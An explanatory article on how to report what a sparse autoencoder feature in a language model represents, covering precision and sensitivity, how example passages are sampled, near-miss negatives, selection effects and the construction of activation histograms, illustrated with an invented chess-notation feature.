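# How to report what a learned feature means: descriptions, examples, activation histograms and selection

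## What a learned feature is and what a report about one claims

A learned feature is a direction in a neural network's internal activity that a second, smaller network has found, and that researchers hope stands for one recognisable thing, such as Hebrew text or DNA sequences. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside such models, now produce features by the thousand and publish claims about what particular ones represent. Such a claim usually comes with a few passages on which the feature fires, a histogram of how strongly it fires, a short written description and a score for that description. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the reverse-engineering of a network into three steps: break it into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. A feature report covers the second and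 third steps, and both will go wrong if the parts were badly chosen in the first.

### From neurons to features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or sometimes single characters. At every token, each layer of the model produces a list of numbers, and this list is the layer's internal activity. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), from the AI company Anthropic, studies one layer of a small model, where the list has 512 entries, one for each neuron.

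Individual neurons are mostly hard to interpret. One neuron in that model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text, so knowing only that it is on doesn't tell you which of the four is present. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more things than it has neurons by giving each thing its own combination of neurons, which works tolerably well as long as few of those things are present at once.

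Superposition is probably not the only cause of mixed neurons. Bricken and colleagues also trained models in which only one neuron could fire at a time, and the neurons were still mixed. A small calculation shows why. Suppose a single on-off neuron has to help predict the next token in four equally common situations, each with its own right answer. If it fires in only one of them, the model gets that one right and guesses among three answers the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires in two of them, the model always guesses between two answers, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron. Larger components don't work as units of analysis either. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that attention heads, which move information between tokens, are also polysemantic, and that whole layers are too coarse.

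A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a way round this. It is a small network that learns to rebuild the model's internal activity out of a few features at a time, drawn from a stock that is usually much larger than the number of neurons. Its first half, the encoder, takes the activity vector x at one token. For each feature i it subtracts a fixed offset from x, forms a weighted sum of the entries, adds a constant that belongs to that feature, and turns any negative result into zero. What comes out is the feature's activation, fᵢ(x), the strength with which it fires on that token; zero means it is off. The second half, the decoder, holds one direction dᵢ for each feature, a vector as long as x itself, and adds the directions up in proportion to their activations:

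x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

The bias b is a fixed vector, the same for every token. Training pushes the rebuilt vector towards the original and penalizes total activation, so most features are zero on most tokens. Bricken and colleagues trained on about 8 billion activity vectors and concentrated on a run with 4,096 features, eight for every neuron. If a hypothetical feature detects chess notation, the sum on the last token of "Nf3" might contain 6.0 times the chess direction, 1.5 times a direction for short alphanumeric codes, a handful of other terms, and zeros for the other 4,000 or so features. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, still write the decomposition this way.

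The encoder determines when a feature fires, and the decoder direction determines what it adds to the activity, so an accurate description of when a feature fires does not by itself explain what it does. Neel Nanda, who replicated the work on another one-layer model, found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a feature's encoder and decoder weights (1 would mean the same direction).

A feature is a learned approximation to something in the model, whereas a neuron is part of the model itself, as Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) point out in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) calls a feature a candidate unit of analysis and does not assume that it is a concept. The approximation is also imperfect. In the main run of Bricken and colleagues, the rebuilt activity preserved 79% of the improvement in prediction that the original layer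 provides.

### Precision, sensitivity and an ambiguous word

An SAE's dictionary is the full set of features it has learned. A feature's density is the share of tokens in a corpus on which its activation is above zero. The corpus is the body of text that researchers run through the model.

Precision and sensitivity are the main measures of how well a description fits a feature. Precision is the share of the feature's active tokens that fit the description. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of tokens fitting the description on which the feature is active. Suppose the invented chess feature is active on 800 tokens of a million-token corpus, 1,000 tokens are chess notation, and 600 tokens are both. The density is then 800/1,000,000, or 0.08%, the precision is 600/800, or 75%, and the sensitivity is 600/1,000, or 60%.

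A bad description can easily score well on precision or sensitivity alone. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of six pictures (dog, cat, dog, bear, monkey, flamingo) and a neuron that fires on the three pets. The description "pet" scores perfectly on both measures. "Animal" has perfect precision, because every picture that fires the neuron shows an animal, but a sensitivity of only one half, while "dog" has perfect sensitivity but a precision of two thirds.

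Bricken and colleagues use "specificity" to mean precision, that is, how often the context is present when the feature is on. In medical statistics, the word means the true-negative rate, the share of cases without the condition that test negative. That rate is nearly useless for anything rare. The invented chess feature stays off on 998,800 of the 999,000 tokens that are not chess notation, a true-negative rate of 99.98%. If it fired wrongly on 5,400 of those tokens instead of 200, its precision would fall to 10%, but its true-negative rate would still be 99.5%. A report of "99.5% specificity" that doesn't define the term could therefore describe a feature that is wrong nine out of ten times it fires.

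Papers can also swap the meanings of "precision" and "recall". Oikarinen and colleagues treat the description as a predictor of the neuron, so their recall is the precision of the chess example, and their precision is its recall. "Sensitivity" has at least two further meanings. Tian and colleagues use it for the chance that a feature fires on new text resembling its activating examples, with no description involved, and *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* uses it for the chance that the feature stays on when someone paraphrases the text. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial data whose true features are known, keeps the ordinary classifier definitions, and counts any activation above zero as firing. A writer can avoid this ambiguity by adding a sentence that spells out the fraction in words.

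### Three claims and the evidence for each

A report can claim that a particular feature means X, that most features in a dictionary are interpretable, or that the model uses X. Readers often take evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

Saying "this feature means chess notation" predicts where the feature will and will not fire, so the description should be tested on text that wasn't used to write it. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 SAE studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) grade the evidence for such descriptions. They consider it weak if it consists only of selected activating examples, and moderate if the description correctly predicts whether the feature fires on unseen positive and negative examples. The evidence is stronger if the description also holds for negative examples chosen to be difficult and distinguishes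 the feature from similar ones.

The low grade for activating examples makes sense, because they cannot show what a feature misses. Tian and colleagues had a language model write new passages resembling each feature's activating examples, then checked whether the feature fired on them. They compared the results with the automated interpretability score, which measures how well a language model can predict where a feature fires from its description alone. Of 1,347 features scoring 0.9 or more, 82 (roughly 6%) fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth. Bad imitation does not seem to explain the failures. Human raters who did not know each passage's origin judged 79% of the passages that failed to activate the feature indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of genuine activating passages. Activating examples alone do not reveal which features have this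 problem.

"Most features in this dictionary are interpretable" is a claim about a population, and individual cases can't establish it, however many good ones there are. It requires evidence from the whole dictionary or from a sample drawn by a rule that ignores how the features look. Bricken and colleagues use their detailed cases as an existence proof. To assess the typical feature, one author scored 412 bands of activation strength across 162 features and neurons, without knowing which were features and which were neurons. The median band scored 12 out of 14 for features and 0 for neurons.

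Even with a fair sample, a claim about "most features" depends on how the features are counted. Zhang and Wang examined hundreds of SAEs and found that the ten most frequently firing features supply a median of 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and over 30% in some dictionaries. They also found that the most dominant features, those with the largest share of activation, are systematically less interpretable than the rest. The claim that most features are interpretable may therefore hold when each feature counts equally but hold much less well when features are weighted by their share of activation, so a report should state which weighting it uses.

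The claim "the model uses X" is the hardest to support, because activations alone cannot settle it. An SAE learns from the activations of one layer, and could pick up structure in the text that no later part of the model uses. The evidence has to come from changing the feature's value, either by setting it to zero (an ablation) and seeing which predictions get worse, or by holding it at a high value and seeing what the model writes.

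Even a successful intervention can point to the wrong variable. Lamsiyah and colleagues give a toy case, after an argument by Makelov and colleagues. Let the activity be three numbers, (2, 0, 1) on input A and (0, 0, 0) on input B, and let the output be the sum of the second and third. The first number differs between the inputs but doesn't affect the output. The second can affect the output but is zero on both inputs, so the third accounts for the whole difference in output. Suppose a researcher takes the direction that weights the first two numbers equally and sets B's value along it to A's. B becomes (1, 1, 0), and its output changes from 0 to 1, which matches A's. The researcher appears to have found the variable responsible for the difference, but that variable is the third number, which didn't change. Ablation can produce the opposite error, because a backup pathway can make a feature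 that the model uses look unnecessary.

### The five claims of Bricken and colleagues

For each feature that they present in detail, among them ones for Arabic script, DNA, Hebrew and base64 (a way of writing binary data as letters, digits and two symbols), Bricken and colleagues try to establish five things:

1. When the feature is on, the context is usually present (precision).
2. When the context is present, the feature is usually on (sensitivity).
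3. The feature causes appropriate behaviour downstream.
4. The feature does not correspond to any single neuron.
5. Dictionary learning on a different model finds a similar feature.

To test the first three, they needed a proxy that could automatically judge whether a token belongs to the context, independently of the feature. For DNA, the proxy measures how much more likely a string is under random draws from the letters A, T, C and G than under the general statistics of the corpus. The DNA feature's activations have a correlation of 0.8 with this proxy, and the feature was right in most of the disagreements that the authors inspected. For example, the space in "TGG AGT" is enough to make the proxy miss that string. The base64 feature has a correlation of only 0.38. The authors mostly attribute this to the proxy too, since it also accepts hexadecimal strings, which have their own feature.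 That is plausible, but a weak proxy also makes it easy to interpret a low correlation in the feature's favor.

The evidence for the downstream claim is that the tokens the DNA feature most promotes are combinations such as AGT and GCC. The best-matching neuron has a correlation of 0.18 with the base64 feature and 0.1 with the Hebrew feature. The "different model" is a second transformer with the same design, trained on the same dataset from a different random starting point. Its closest counterparts to the original features have correlations with them of 0.92 (DNA), 0.85 (base64) and 0.92 (Hebrew).

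Precision and sensitivity help show what the feature means, and the downstream effect helps show whether the model uses it. The comparison with neurons shows that the SAE was worth training. The match in a second model makes it less likely that the feature is an accident of one training run, but a feature that recurs can still be mislabeled, as Lamsiyah and colleagues note. None of these five results evaluates the dictionary as a whole.

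### Where selection enters

A report can be accurate in every line and still mislead, because someone chose the feature, the corpus, the examples, the description and the score.

Bricken and colleagues say their detailed features are "cherry-picked to be easier to analyze", since a proxy for something like text about fantasy games would be hard to write. Other filters are easier to miss. *ScopeSAE* (2026) scores 100 features drawn uniformly at random, but from a pool that has already passed two filters and is called "interpretable features". Tian and colleagues began with 10,000 features, kept 2,061, and warn that their filters may favour simple ones. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a model that predicts protein structure, discloses more than most papers. It describes an earlier design that compared stable with unstable features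 and found no difference, so readers know that the final panel was not the only one.

Researchers can only see how a feature behaves on the corpus they search. If the invented chess feature also fires on knitting patterns but the corpus contains none, the feature will seem to fire only on chess. A small corpus can also exclude rare features. Tian and colleagues searched 2 million tokens and required 15 activating examples, so their study left out any feature that fired fewer than 15 times in those tokens.

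Someone then picks passages from the corpus to display, usually the ones that activate the feature most strongly. Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons seem to respond to a single concept at their highest activations but respond to several at lower ones.

*DECODE* (2026) notes that SAE features lack ground-truth explanations and that different explainer models often contradict each other about the same feature. Researchers therefore have room to choose which description to report. Someone who generates three descriptions and reports one has made a selection, even if that one is the best.

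The score depends on the passages in the test. *SAEBench* (2025) rates a description on 14 sequences per feature: ten random, two with the highest activations and two sampled in proportion to activation. One wrong call changes the accuracy by seven percentage points. Purely random passages have a worse problem because they can miss rare features entirely. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A uniform random test set would probably contain neither, so it would lack the Los Angeles mentions that refute a description naming only Socrates.

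## Choosing the examples: strongest, random and spread across the activation range

The impression that a set of example passages gives of a feature depends heavily on how someone drew the set. The invented chess-notation feature shows by how much. Give it a new and larger corpus of 100 million tokens, on which it is active 10,000 times, a density of 0.01%, with activations that run from just above zero to 10:

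| Activation | Active tokens | Share that are chess notation | Chess tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 6,000 | 20% | 1,200 |
| 1 to 5 | 3,000 | 70% | 2,100 |
| 5 to 10 | 1,000 | 98% | 980 |
| All | 10,000 | 43% | 4,280 |

The description "chess notation" has a precision of 4,280/10,000, or 43%. The corpus holds 8,000 tokens of chess notation, so the description's sensitivity is 4,280/8,000, or about 54%. Because it fits the strong activations very well but the weak ones, which are the majority, poorly, thirty real examples can make it look excellent or poor depending on how they are chosen.

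### Taking the strongest

The usual procedure is to run the model over the corpus, record the feature's activation on every token, sort the tokens by activation, and print the k highest, each with some surrounding text. With k = 30, the list for the invented feature would contain 29 or 30 chess passages.

Those passages correctly show what activates the feature most strongly in this corpus, but they are only the top 0.3% of its active tokens and give no information about the other 99.7%. Searching more text makes the top examples more extreme without making them more representative. If someone ran the same feature over a billion tokens of similar text and again printed thirty examples, those thirty would be the top 0.03%.

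### Drawing from the whole range

The simplest alternative is to sample uniformly from all active tokens. A sample of 30 would contain about 13 chess passages, and the share of passages that fit the description directly estimates its precision. But only about three of the 30 would come from activations above 5. A reader would learn that most of the feature's activations are not about chess, and could easily miss that almost all of the strong ones are.

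Drawing examples separately from each band of activation keeps strong activations well represented even though they are rare, and it lets a reader see how the passages change from one band to the next. For their blind scoring, Bricken and colleagues divided the range between zero and the feature's maximum into 11 intervals of equal width and sampled evenly from them.

A weakness of equal-width intervals is that the largest activation found sets every boundary. If the invented feature's range is divided into four, with a maximum of 10, the lowest interval ends at 2.5. Adding a single token on which the feature reaches 20 moves that boundary to 5. The lowest interval then contains 9,000 of the 10,000 original tokens, the third is empty, and the fourth contains one token. Since searching a larger corpus tends to find a higher maximum, two teams that study the same feature on corpora of different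 sizes will draw different intervals and may report different results for "the lowest quarter of the range". A report that uses equal-width intervals should therefore give the maximum, the size of the corpus and the number of active tokens in each interval.

Quantiles avoid the problem because one extreme token hardly moves their boundaries. The researcher sorts the active tokens by activation and divides them into groups of equal size, such as ten deciles. For the invented feature, each decile holds 1,000 tokens. The lowest six deciles cover activations from 0 to 1, the next three cover 1 to 5, and the top decile covers 5 to 10. Ten examples from each decile would therefore include 60 weak activations, 30 middling ones and 10 strong ones, and about 43 of the 100 would be chess passages. This is uniform sampling with a fixed quota for each decile, so it gives the right overall precision without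 correction. But most of the examples are still weak activations, and a change between 5 and 10 would be hard to see because that whole range falls in one decile.

### Undoing the effect of the bands

Ten examples from each of the three bands in the table would give about 2, 7 and 10 chess passages, 19 of 30 in all, or 63%. This is a fair picture of each band and a wrong picture of the feature, because a third of the examples come from a band that holds a tenth of the active tokens. The correction is to weight each band by its true size:

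p = Σₖ wₖ pₖ, with wₖ = Nₖ / N

Here pₖ is the share of fitting examples in band k, Nₖ is the number of active tokens in that band, and N is the number of active tokens altogether. The weights for the invented feature are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the estimate is

0.6 × 20% + 0.3 × 70% + 0.1 × 98% = 42.8%

which is the true precision. The calculation needs nothing beyond the band counts, and a report that prints the counts lets any reader do it.

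Banding loses little accuracy. Estimates from ten examples per band would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points, the same as for a uniform draw of thirty, and the reader also gets a separate result for each band. If the overall figure matters most, it is better to take 18, 9 and 3 examples, in proportion to the bands, which cuts the standard error to about 7 points. With ten per band, one more misfit in the lowest band lowers the estimate by 6 points, compared with 1 point in the highest, so if there is time to label a few more passages, it is usually better to choose weak ones.

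Bricken and colleagues extend the same idea to tokens on which the feature is off. When they test how well a description predicts activations, they give each token from a random passage a weight of 1. Each token from an activation interval gets a weight equal to the feature's density times the share of the feature's active tokens in that interval. They call this importance scoring and regard it as the principled correction. On the invented feature, a passage from the top band would get a weight of 0.0001 × 0.1, or 0.00001.

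Nearly all the weight goes to random passages, where the feature is almost always off, so a description can score well by implying that the feature never fires. Bricken and colleagues also note that even a small rate of false alarms ruins a description's score, because true activations are so rare. Weighting within the active tokens is safe for estimating precision, but inactive tokens swamp everything else when they are included in the same average. Reporting the active and inactive results separately is more informative.

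### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose that someone draws 20 active tokens at random and all 20 fit the description. If a share m of the active tokens are misfits, the chance of seeing none in n random draws is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for m gives the largest share of misfits that the result leaves plausible:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 20, the bound is 13.9%, so a perfect score on 20 random examples is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a feature that is wrong about one time in seven. The bound is close to 3/n except in very small samples. Lowering it to 5% takes 59 examples with no errors, and lowering it to 1% takes 299.

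The formula assumes random draws, so it doesn't apply to top examples. Finding that the 20 strongest activations are all on chess text doesn't show what the feature's other activations are on. If 20 random draws from the lowest band all fit, the 14% bound applies to that band.

Small random samples are much better for exposing a badly wrong description than for confirming a good one. Five examples drawn uniformly from those that activate the invented feature would all be about chess only 1.4% of the time, so a reader would almost always see that something besides chess activates it.

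### Passages on which the feature is off

Tokens on which a feature fires can't show what it misses, and random passages from the corpus seldom help when the feature is rare. A hundred random passages of 32 tokens contain 3,200 tokens, including on average only a third of one token on which the invented feature fires and a quarter of one token of chess notation. That is too little to measure sensitivity, though random passages can show whether a description is so loose that it would fit ordinary text.

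Random passages are also too easy as negative examples. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) explains why. A feature may fire on a word wherever it occurs, or only when it occurs in a certain kind of text. Telling these apart requires passages that contain the word in other kinds of text, and random passages seldom contain the word at all.

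Near-miss negatives are passages chosen because they resemble the activating ones, even though the feature is off. Bricken and colleagues take the tokens that activate the feature most and look for the same tokens in other contexts. For a feature that fires on "the" in text about machine learning, they show ten passages with "the" in text about other things. Paulo and colleagues suggest using passages that activate other features with nearly the same decoder direction. They cite work in which a significant fraction of existing descriptions failed to distinguish a feature from its close neighbours. For SAEs that set activations below a threshold to zero, one can also use passages on which the feature came close to the threshold without crossing it.

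These methods catch different mistakes. For the invented feature, the same-token method would find "e4" inside a hexadecimal colour code, which tests whether the feature activates on that token outside chess. The neighbour method might find notation for draughts or shogi, which tests whether "chess" is too narrow a description. If the feature doesn't activate in such passages, that supports the narrower description.

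Checking sensitivity requires examples of chess notation on which the feature is inactive. The corpus contains 3,720 such tokens, but finding them requires searching for chess notation directly with a proxy. In a random sample of twenty tokens from the proxy's matches, the feature would be inactive on about nine.

A near-miss set is hard by design, so a description's error rate is usually higher on it than on ordinary text. A description that fails on 30% of near misses may fail on one ordinary passage in ten thousand. The near-miss error rate is useful for comparing descriptions, provided they are all tested on the same set.

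### What the choice does to the description

A language model often writes the description from the examples, so the choice of examples affects the description as well as the evidence for it. Paulo and colleagues measured this effect on more than 500 features. They showed an explainer model, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 passages of 32 tokens each and asked for a description. The passages were the strongest activating ones in one condition, random activating ones in another, and an equal number from each quantile of the activation range in a third. Paulo and colleagues then scored each description on 100 activating passages, ten from each decile, and 100 non-activating ones.

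| Examples shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random active passages | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Quantiles | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Strongest | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

The figures are medians, and a description taken from another feature scores about 0.51. In detection, a language model uses the description to pick out the passages that activate the feature. In fuzzing, it judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. The embedding score measures how similar the passage and the description are, using a small model. Random and quantile sampling score nearly the same, as expected if quantile sampling is random sampling with quotas. Descriptions from top examples do worse on fuzzing and detection. They produce fewer false positives but miss more of the passages that activate the feature, especially in the weaker activation deciles.

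However, top examples do better on the embedding score. Paulo and colleagues describe the descriptions based on top examples as more concise and specific, and a short text on one topic may be easier for a small model to match with passages. The ranking of sampling methods therefore depends partly on which score researchers report.

The differences in the medians are also small. Cutting the number of examples from 40 to 10 lowers the median fuzzing and detection scores by 0.03, about as much as switching to top examples does. Scores for individual features change much more, in both directions. Given the strongest passages for one feature, the explainer described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. Given passages from the whole activation range, it added "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, which suggests that the feature responds at least partly to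 the spelling. The broader description scored 0.95 on fuzzing and 0.93 on detection, compared with 0.80 and 0.74 for the narrow one.

Another feature showed the opposite result. The explainer described it as food and events with food, often leftovers, when given the strongest passages, and that description scored 0.89 on both tests. When given passages from across the range, it described words near prepositions and articles that signal possession or quantity. That description scored 0.57 and 0.54, hardly better than a description of the wrong feature. The weak activations had apparently obscured a pattern that was clear in the strong ones. Showing an explainer the full range is still the better default, but it will sometimes produce vague descriptions.

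The case for using examples from the full activation range is much stronger for testing a description than for writing one. Paulo and colleagues point out that a test that also used only top examples would have missed the weakness of descriptions written from them. A researcher can reasonably write a description from the passages that make the pattern clearest, as long as the test passages come from the full range.

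De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion* to test a language model trained to write text that strongly activates a given direction in another model's activity. They compared its output with top examples from a corpus on 512 features, 128 from each quarter of the density range. Each feature's test set had 20 activating windows of 64 tokens, five from each of four equal-width activation bands, plus ten windows with zero activation and ten near misses that stayed below the SAE's threshold. When a band had too few windows, they made up the shortfall with additional windows with strong activation, which they excluded from the per-band results. The test windows came from a different corpus than the windows shown to the explainer.

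De Schamphelaere and colleagues based each description on the 16 corpus windows where the feature activated most strongly. Using these descriptions, a judge model accepted 71% of the activating test windows and rejected 91% of the others, but it accepted only 37% of the windows in the lowest activation band. This fits what Paulo and colleagues found with a different model and judge. It doesn't prove that examples from the whole activation range would have helped, because De Schamphelaere and colleagues did not try any, and weak activations may be hard to describe from any examples.

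The generated texts were even more extreme. On 30% of the features, the best of eight was expected to activate the feature more strongly than anything in 10 million tokens of corpus text. Descriptions written from the 16 strongest generated texts were narrower, and the judge using them accepted 38% of the activating windows and rejected 99% of the others. The researchers illustrated this with one feature, drawn from 36 where the corpus windows clearly produced better descriptions. Its four strongest generated texts were all sentences about an analysis that identified many known items, mostly chemical compounds, and the explainer described that template. The corpus windows varied more, and from them the explainer wrote a description of verbs for scientific discovery in general. The average of the share of activating windows accepted and the share of other windows rejected was 0.62 for the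 template description and 0.88 for the verb description.

Stronger examples may not explain the narrower descriptions, because the generated texts were also less varied than corpus windows, and the explainer saw about half as much text (545 tokens against 1,021). Picking 16 of the 64 generated texts for variety instead of strength raised acceptance only to 40%, perhaps because all 64 tended to show the same aspect of the feature.

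### Do the weak activations matter?

Bricken and colleagues make a reasonable case for top examples, arguing that strong activations have larger effects on the model's predictions, so interpreting those correctly matters most. In their one-layer model, almost every step between a feature's activation and the output scores is linear, so an activation of 8 changes the scores about eight times as much as an activation of 1, apart from a rescaling step. When they switched off their Arabic-script feature, the predictions changed more where the feature had been more active.

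They caution that for models with many layers, the argument rests on conjectures and heuristics, and that continuity guarantees only that activations very close to zero have small effects. Later layers can contain thresholds, so a weak activation that crosses one might matter more than a strong activation that comes when the outcome is already settled.

Even where the argument holds, it is about individual tokens, and weak activations are far more numerous than strong ones. If the average activation in each band of the invented feature is the band's midpoint, tokens with activations below 5 supply 62% of the feature's total activation. A magnitude-weighted histogram would show this. Top examples would therefore be a poor guide to most of the feature's influence, even though they describe the most influential tokens well. The lowest band supplies only 15% of the total, though, so the argument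 is still a good reply to someone who wants to reject the chess description because of activations below 1.

The purpose of the description also matters. Someone explaining one strong activation in one passage can probably ignore the weak ones, but someone using the feature as an alarm for chess notation can't. If the alarm sounds whenever the invented feature is active, 57% of alarms are false. Raising the threshold to 5 makes 98% of alarms correct, but the alarm then catches only 980 of the 8,000 chess tokens, or 12%. Top examples can therefore help to support the claim "this feature means chess notation above an activation of 5", if the report states the threshold and what lies below it.

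Weak activations may also show how well the SAE has learned a feature. Bricken and colleagues found that their interpretations fitted the higher activation intervals better than the lower ones, and suggest that a learned feature may point in a slightly different direction from the one they wanted to find. Leaving weak activations out of a report hides that possibility from readers.

Work on images suggests that examples from the middle of the activation range can add information. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2025) studied the output neurons of image classifiers, where each neuron stands for one class. On a synthetic dataset, images with middling activations revealed associations in the preceding layer that the strongest images didn't. As a hypothetical example, a cow classifier's highest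 scores might all go to cows on grass, which leaves open whether the grass contributes. Its middling scores might go to cows on beaches and to empty meadows, which would suggest that it does. O'Mahony and colleagues then used mid-range images to retrain models on real benchmark datasets, which reduced the models' reliance on such accidental associations.

That success is decent evidence that the images from the middle of the range contained something useful, but it should be applied to SAE features with caution. Ordinary neurons are active to some degree on most inputs, which O'Mahony and colleagues give as a reason to expect information at every activation level. An SAE feature is inactive on nearly all inputs, and its weak activations could be mostly noise. This needs to be checked for each feature, and reading a dozen passages from the bottom of its range will usually give a first answer.

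### Display choices that also select

After drawing the examples, researchers make several smaller decisions that affect what a reader sees, including how much text to show around each active token. Bricken and colleagues display four tokens on each side, Paulo and colleagues show their explainer 32 tokens in all, and De Schamphelaere and colleagues use windows of 64. These language models read from left to right, so whatever made the feature fire is at or before the active token, possibly far before it. If a reader sees only the four tokens before the active one, a feature that depends on a document's opening sentence will look as if it fired at random. Paulo and colleagues expect their method to handle such long-range features badly, although modest changes in passage length made little difference to their scores.

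The length of text the model itself reads has a larger effect, because it determines which features have any examples at all. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens through Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google, in chunks of 256 tokens. On average, 15% of the features in its 131,000-feature SAEs never fired. This fell to 5% with chunks of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAEs.

Duplicates make a sample look larger than it is. Web text repeats many licences, menus and legal notices, so a top-20 list can contain the same notice many times. If 20 random examples all fit the description but are copies of only 5 distinct texts, the effective sample size is closer to 5, and the upper bound on the share of examples that don't fit rises from 14% to 45%. Exact copies are easy to remove, but near copies, such as one notice with different dates, require a rule for how much overlap is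 too much.

Showing several hits from one document causes a similar problem, because a single annotated chess game could fill the whole display. De Schamphelaere and colleagues allow one window per document among their top examples, and Bricken and colleagues keep only ten tokens from each context. These rules make the examples more varied, but they also change what the sample estimates. If the invented feature's chess tokens came 50 to a document and its other active tokens 2 to a document, there would be about 86 documents with chess and 2,860 without. A random sample with one hit per document would then be only 3% chess, although 43% of the active tokens are chess tokens. Both figures are correct, the first for documents and the second for tokens, so a report has to state which it gives.

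Examples also need their active tokens marked, by colour or by brackets. According to De Schamphelaere and colleagues, Delphi, the software that Paulo and colleagues released, marks a token if its activation exceeds 0.3 of the highest activation in the same passage. De Schamphelaere and colleagues instead mark every token above the SAE's threshold. Under Delphi's relative rule, a token with activation 1 is marked in a passage that peaks at 2 but not in one that peaks at 8. Colour scales that restart in every passage have the same effect, and can give the weakest activation in the corpus the same colour as the strongest. Using a single scale for all passages and printing the activation values prevents this.

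The last choice is the random seed, the number that determines which examples a program draws. A sample is no longer random if someone looks at it and then draws again to get a different one. Five examples drawn uniformly from the invented feature have a 1.4% chance of all being chess passages, so someone who tries 50 seeds has about an even chance of finding such a set, and can truthfully label it "randomly sampled".

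The safeguard is to fix the seed in advance and account for every exclusion. For one display of sample texts, De Schamphelaere and colleagues used a fixed seed to draw targets from the middle half of the results. They report drawing eleven and skipping three, two because they contained personal details and one because the paper's Chinese font lacked the characters. These reasons are innocent, and the counts let a reader check that three exclusions could not have changed the overall impression much.

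## The activation histogram: how to build it and read it

Example passages show what a feature responds to at a few chosen strengths. The activation histogram counts all the tokens in the corpus that activate the feature, grouped by strength, and if its bars are coloured, it also shows how many tokens at each strength fit the description. It takes only a few steps to build, but the choice of axes and colours can change how well the same feature seems to match its description.

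### From raw activations to bars

The researcher runs the corpus through the model and the SAE and records the feature's activation on every token. For the invented chess-notation feature, this gives 100 million numbers, of which 10,000 are above zero. The zeros can't share an axis with the rest, because if the bar for zero were 10 centimetres tall, a single bar for all the other tokens would be a hundredth of a millimetre tall.

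The caption should therefore give the share of zeros, here 99.99%, so that readers can tell a rare feature from a common one. According to *DECODE*, typically less than 1% of an SAE's features are active on an input, but *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) covers features that are active on more than 10% of tokens, or even more than 50%. With the zeros removed, the histogram of such a feature can look just like that of the invented chess feature.

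The positive activations then go into bins, usually of equal width. Narrow bins show more detail but leave few tokens in each bin at the strong end. The invented feature would have about 50 tokens in each bin above 5 with a width of 0.25, but only two with a width of 0.01, too few for a colour split to mean anything. If the bins differ in width, the height of each bar should be its count divided by its width. For example, the invented feature has 6,000 tokens between 0 and 1 and 3,000 between 1 and 5. The second bar is half as tall as the first if it shows raw counts, but an eighth as tall if it shows counts per unit of activation (750 against 6,000), which better shows how quickly strong activations become rare.

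The caption should also give the corpus, the number of tokens and the length of text the model read at a time. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. In the largest, which had 34 million features, about 65% of the features never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens, so their histograms from that sample would have been empty.

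Papers scale activations differently, so an activation of 5 in one paper can mean something different from an activation of 5 in another. An SAE can halve a feature's encoder output and double the length of its decoder vector without changing the rebuilt activity. To remove this ambiguity, Templeton and colleagues multiply the encoder output by the length of the decoder vector, so an output of 3 with a vector of length 2 counts as an activation of 6. They also rescale the model's activity before training. Bricken and colleagues fix the length of every decoder vector at 1, so they don't need the multiplication.

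### How the axes change the impression

Suppose the invented feature's histogram has ten bins of width 1. The first bin contains 6,000 tokens, the next four contain 750 each on average, and the five above 5 contain 200 each. On a linear axis, the bars for those last five bins are a thirtieth as tall as the first and hard to see, although the chess description works best for the tokens in them.

A logarithmic count axis makes the bars for rare, strong activations visible. If the axis starts at 1, a bar of 200 is 61% as tall as a bar of 6,000, and a reader who overlooks the scale will think that strong activations are nearly as common as weak ones. The starting point is arbitrary but greatly affects the relative heights. If the axis starts at 100, the same bar is only 17% as tall.

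Colours on a logarithmic axis are worse, because the height of each colour depends on its position in the bar as well as its count. In the invented feature's first bar, 1,200 of the 6,000 tokens are chess notation, or 20%. The chess colour fills 81% of the bar's height if it is at the bottom, because log 1,200 is 81% of log 6,000, but only 3% if it is at the top. Both plots are drawn correctly, but neither shows the 20% share. The remedy is to use the logarithmic axis only for plain counts and show the colours in a second panel, where every bar has the same height and each colour fills its true share of it.

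Starting the activation axis above zero can also make a description look more accurate than it is. For the invented feature, starting the plot at 1 leaves out 6,000 of the 10,000 active tokens and raises the share that fits the description from 43% to 77%. Starting it at 5 raises the share to 98%. Researchers may have good reasons to leave out very weak activations, but the caption then has to include the number of active tokens omitted.

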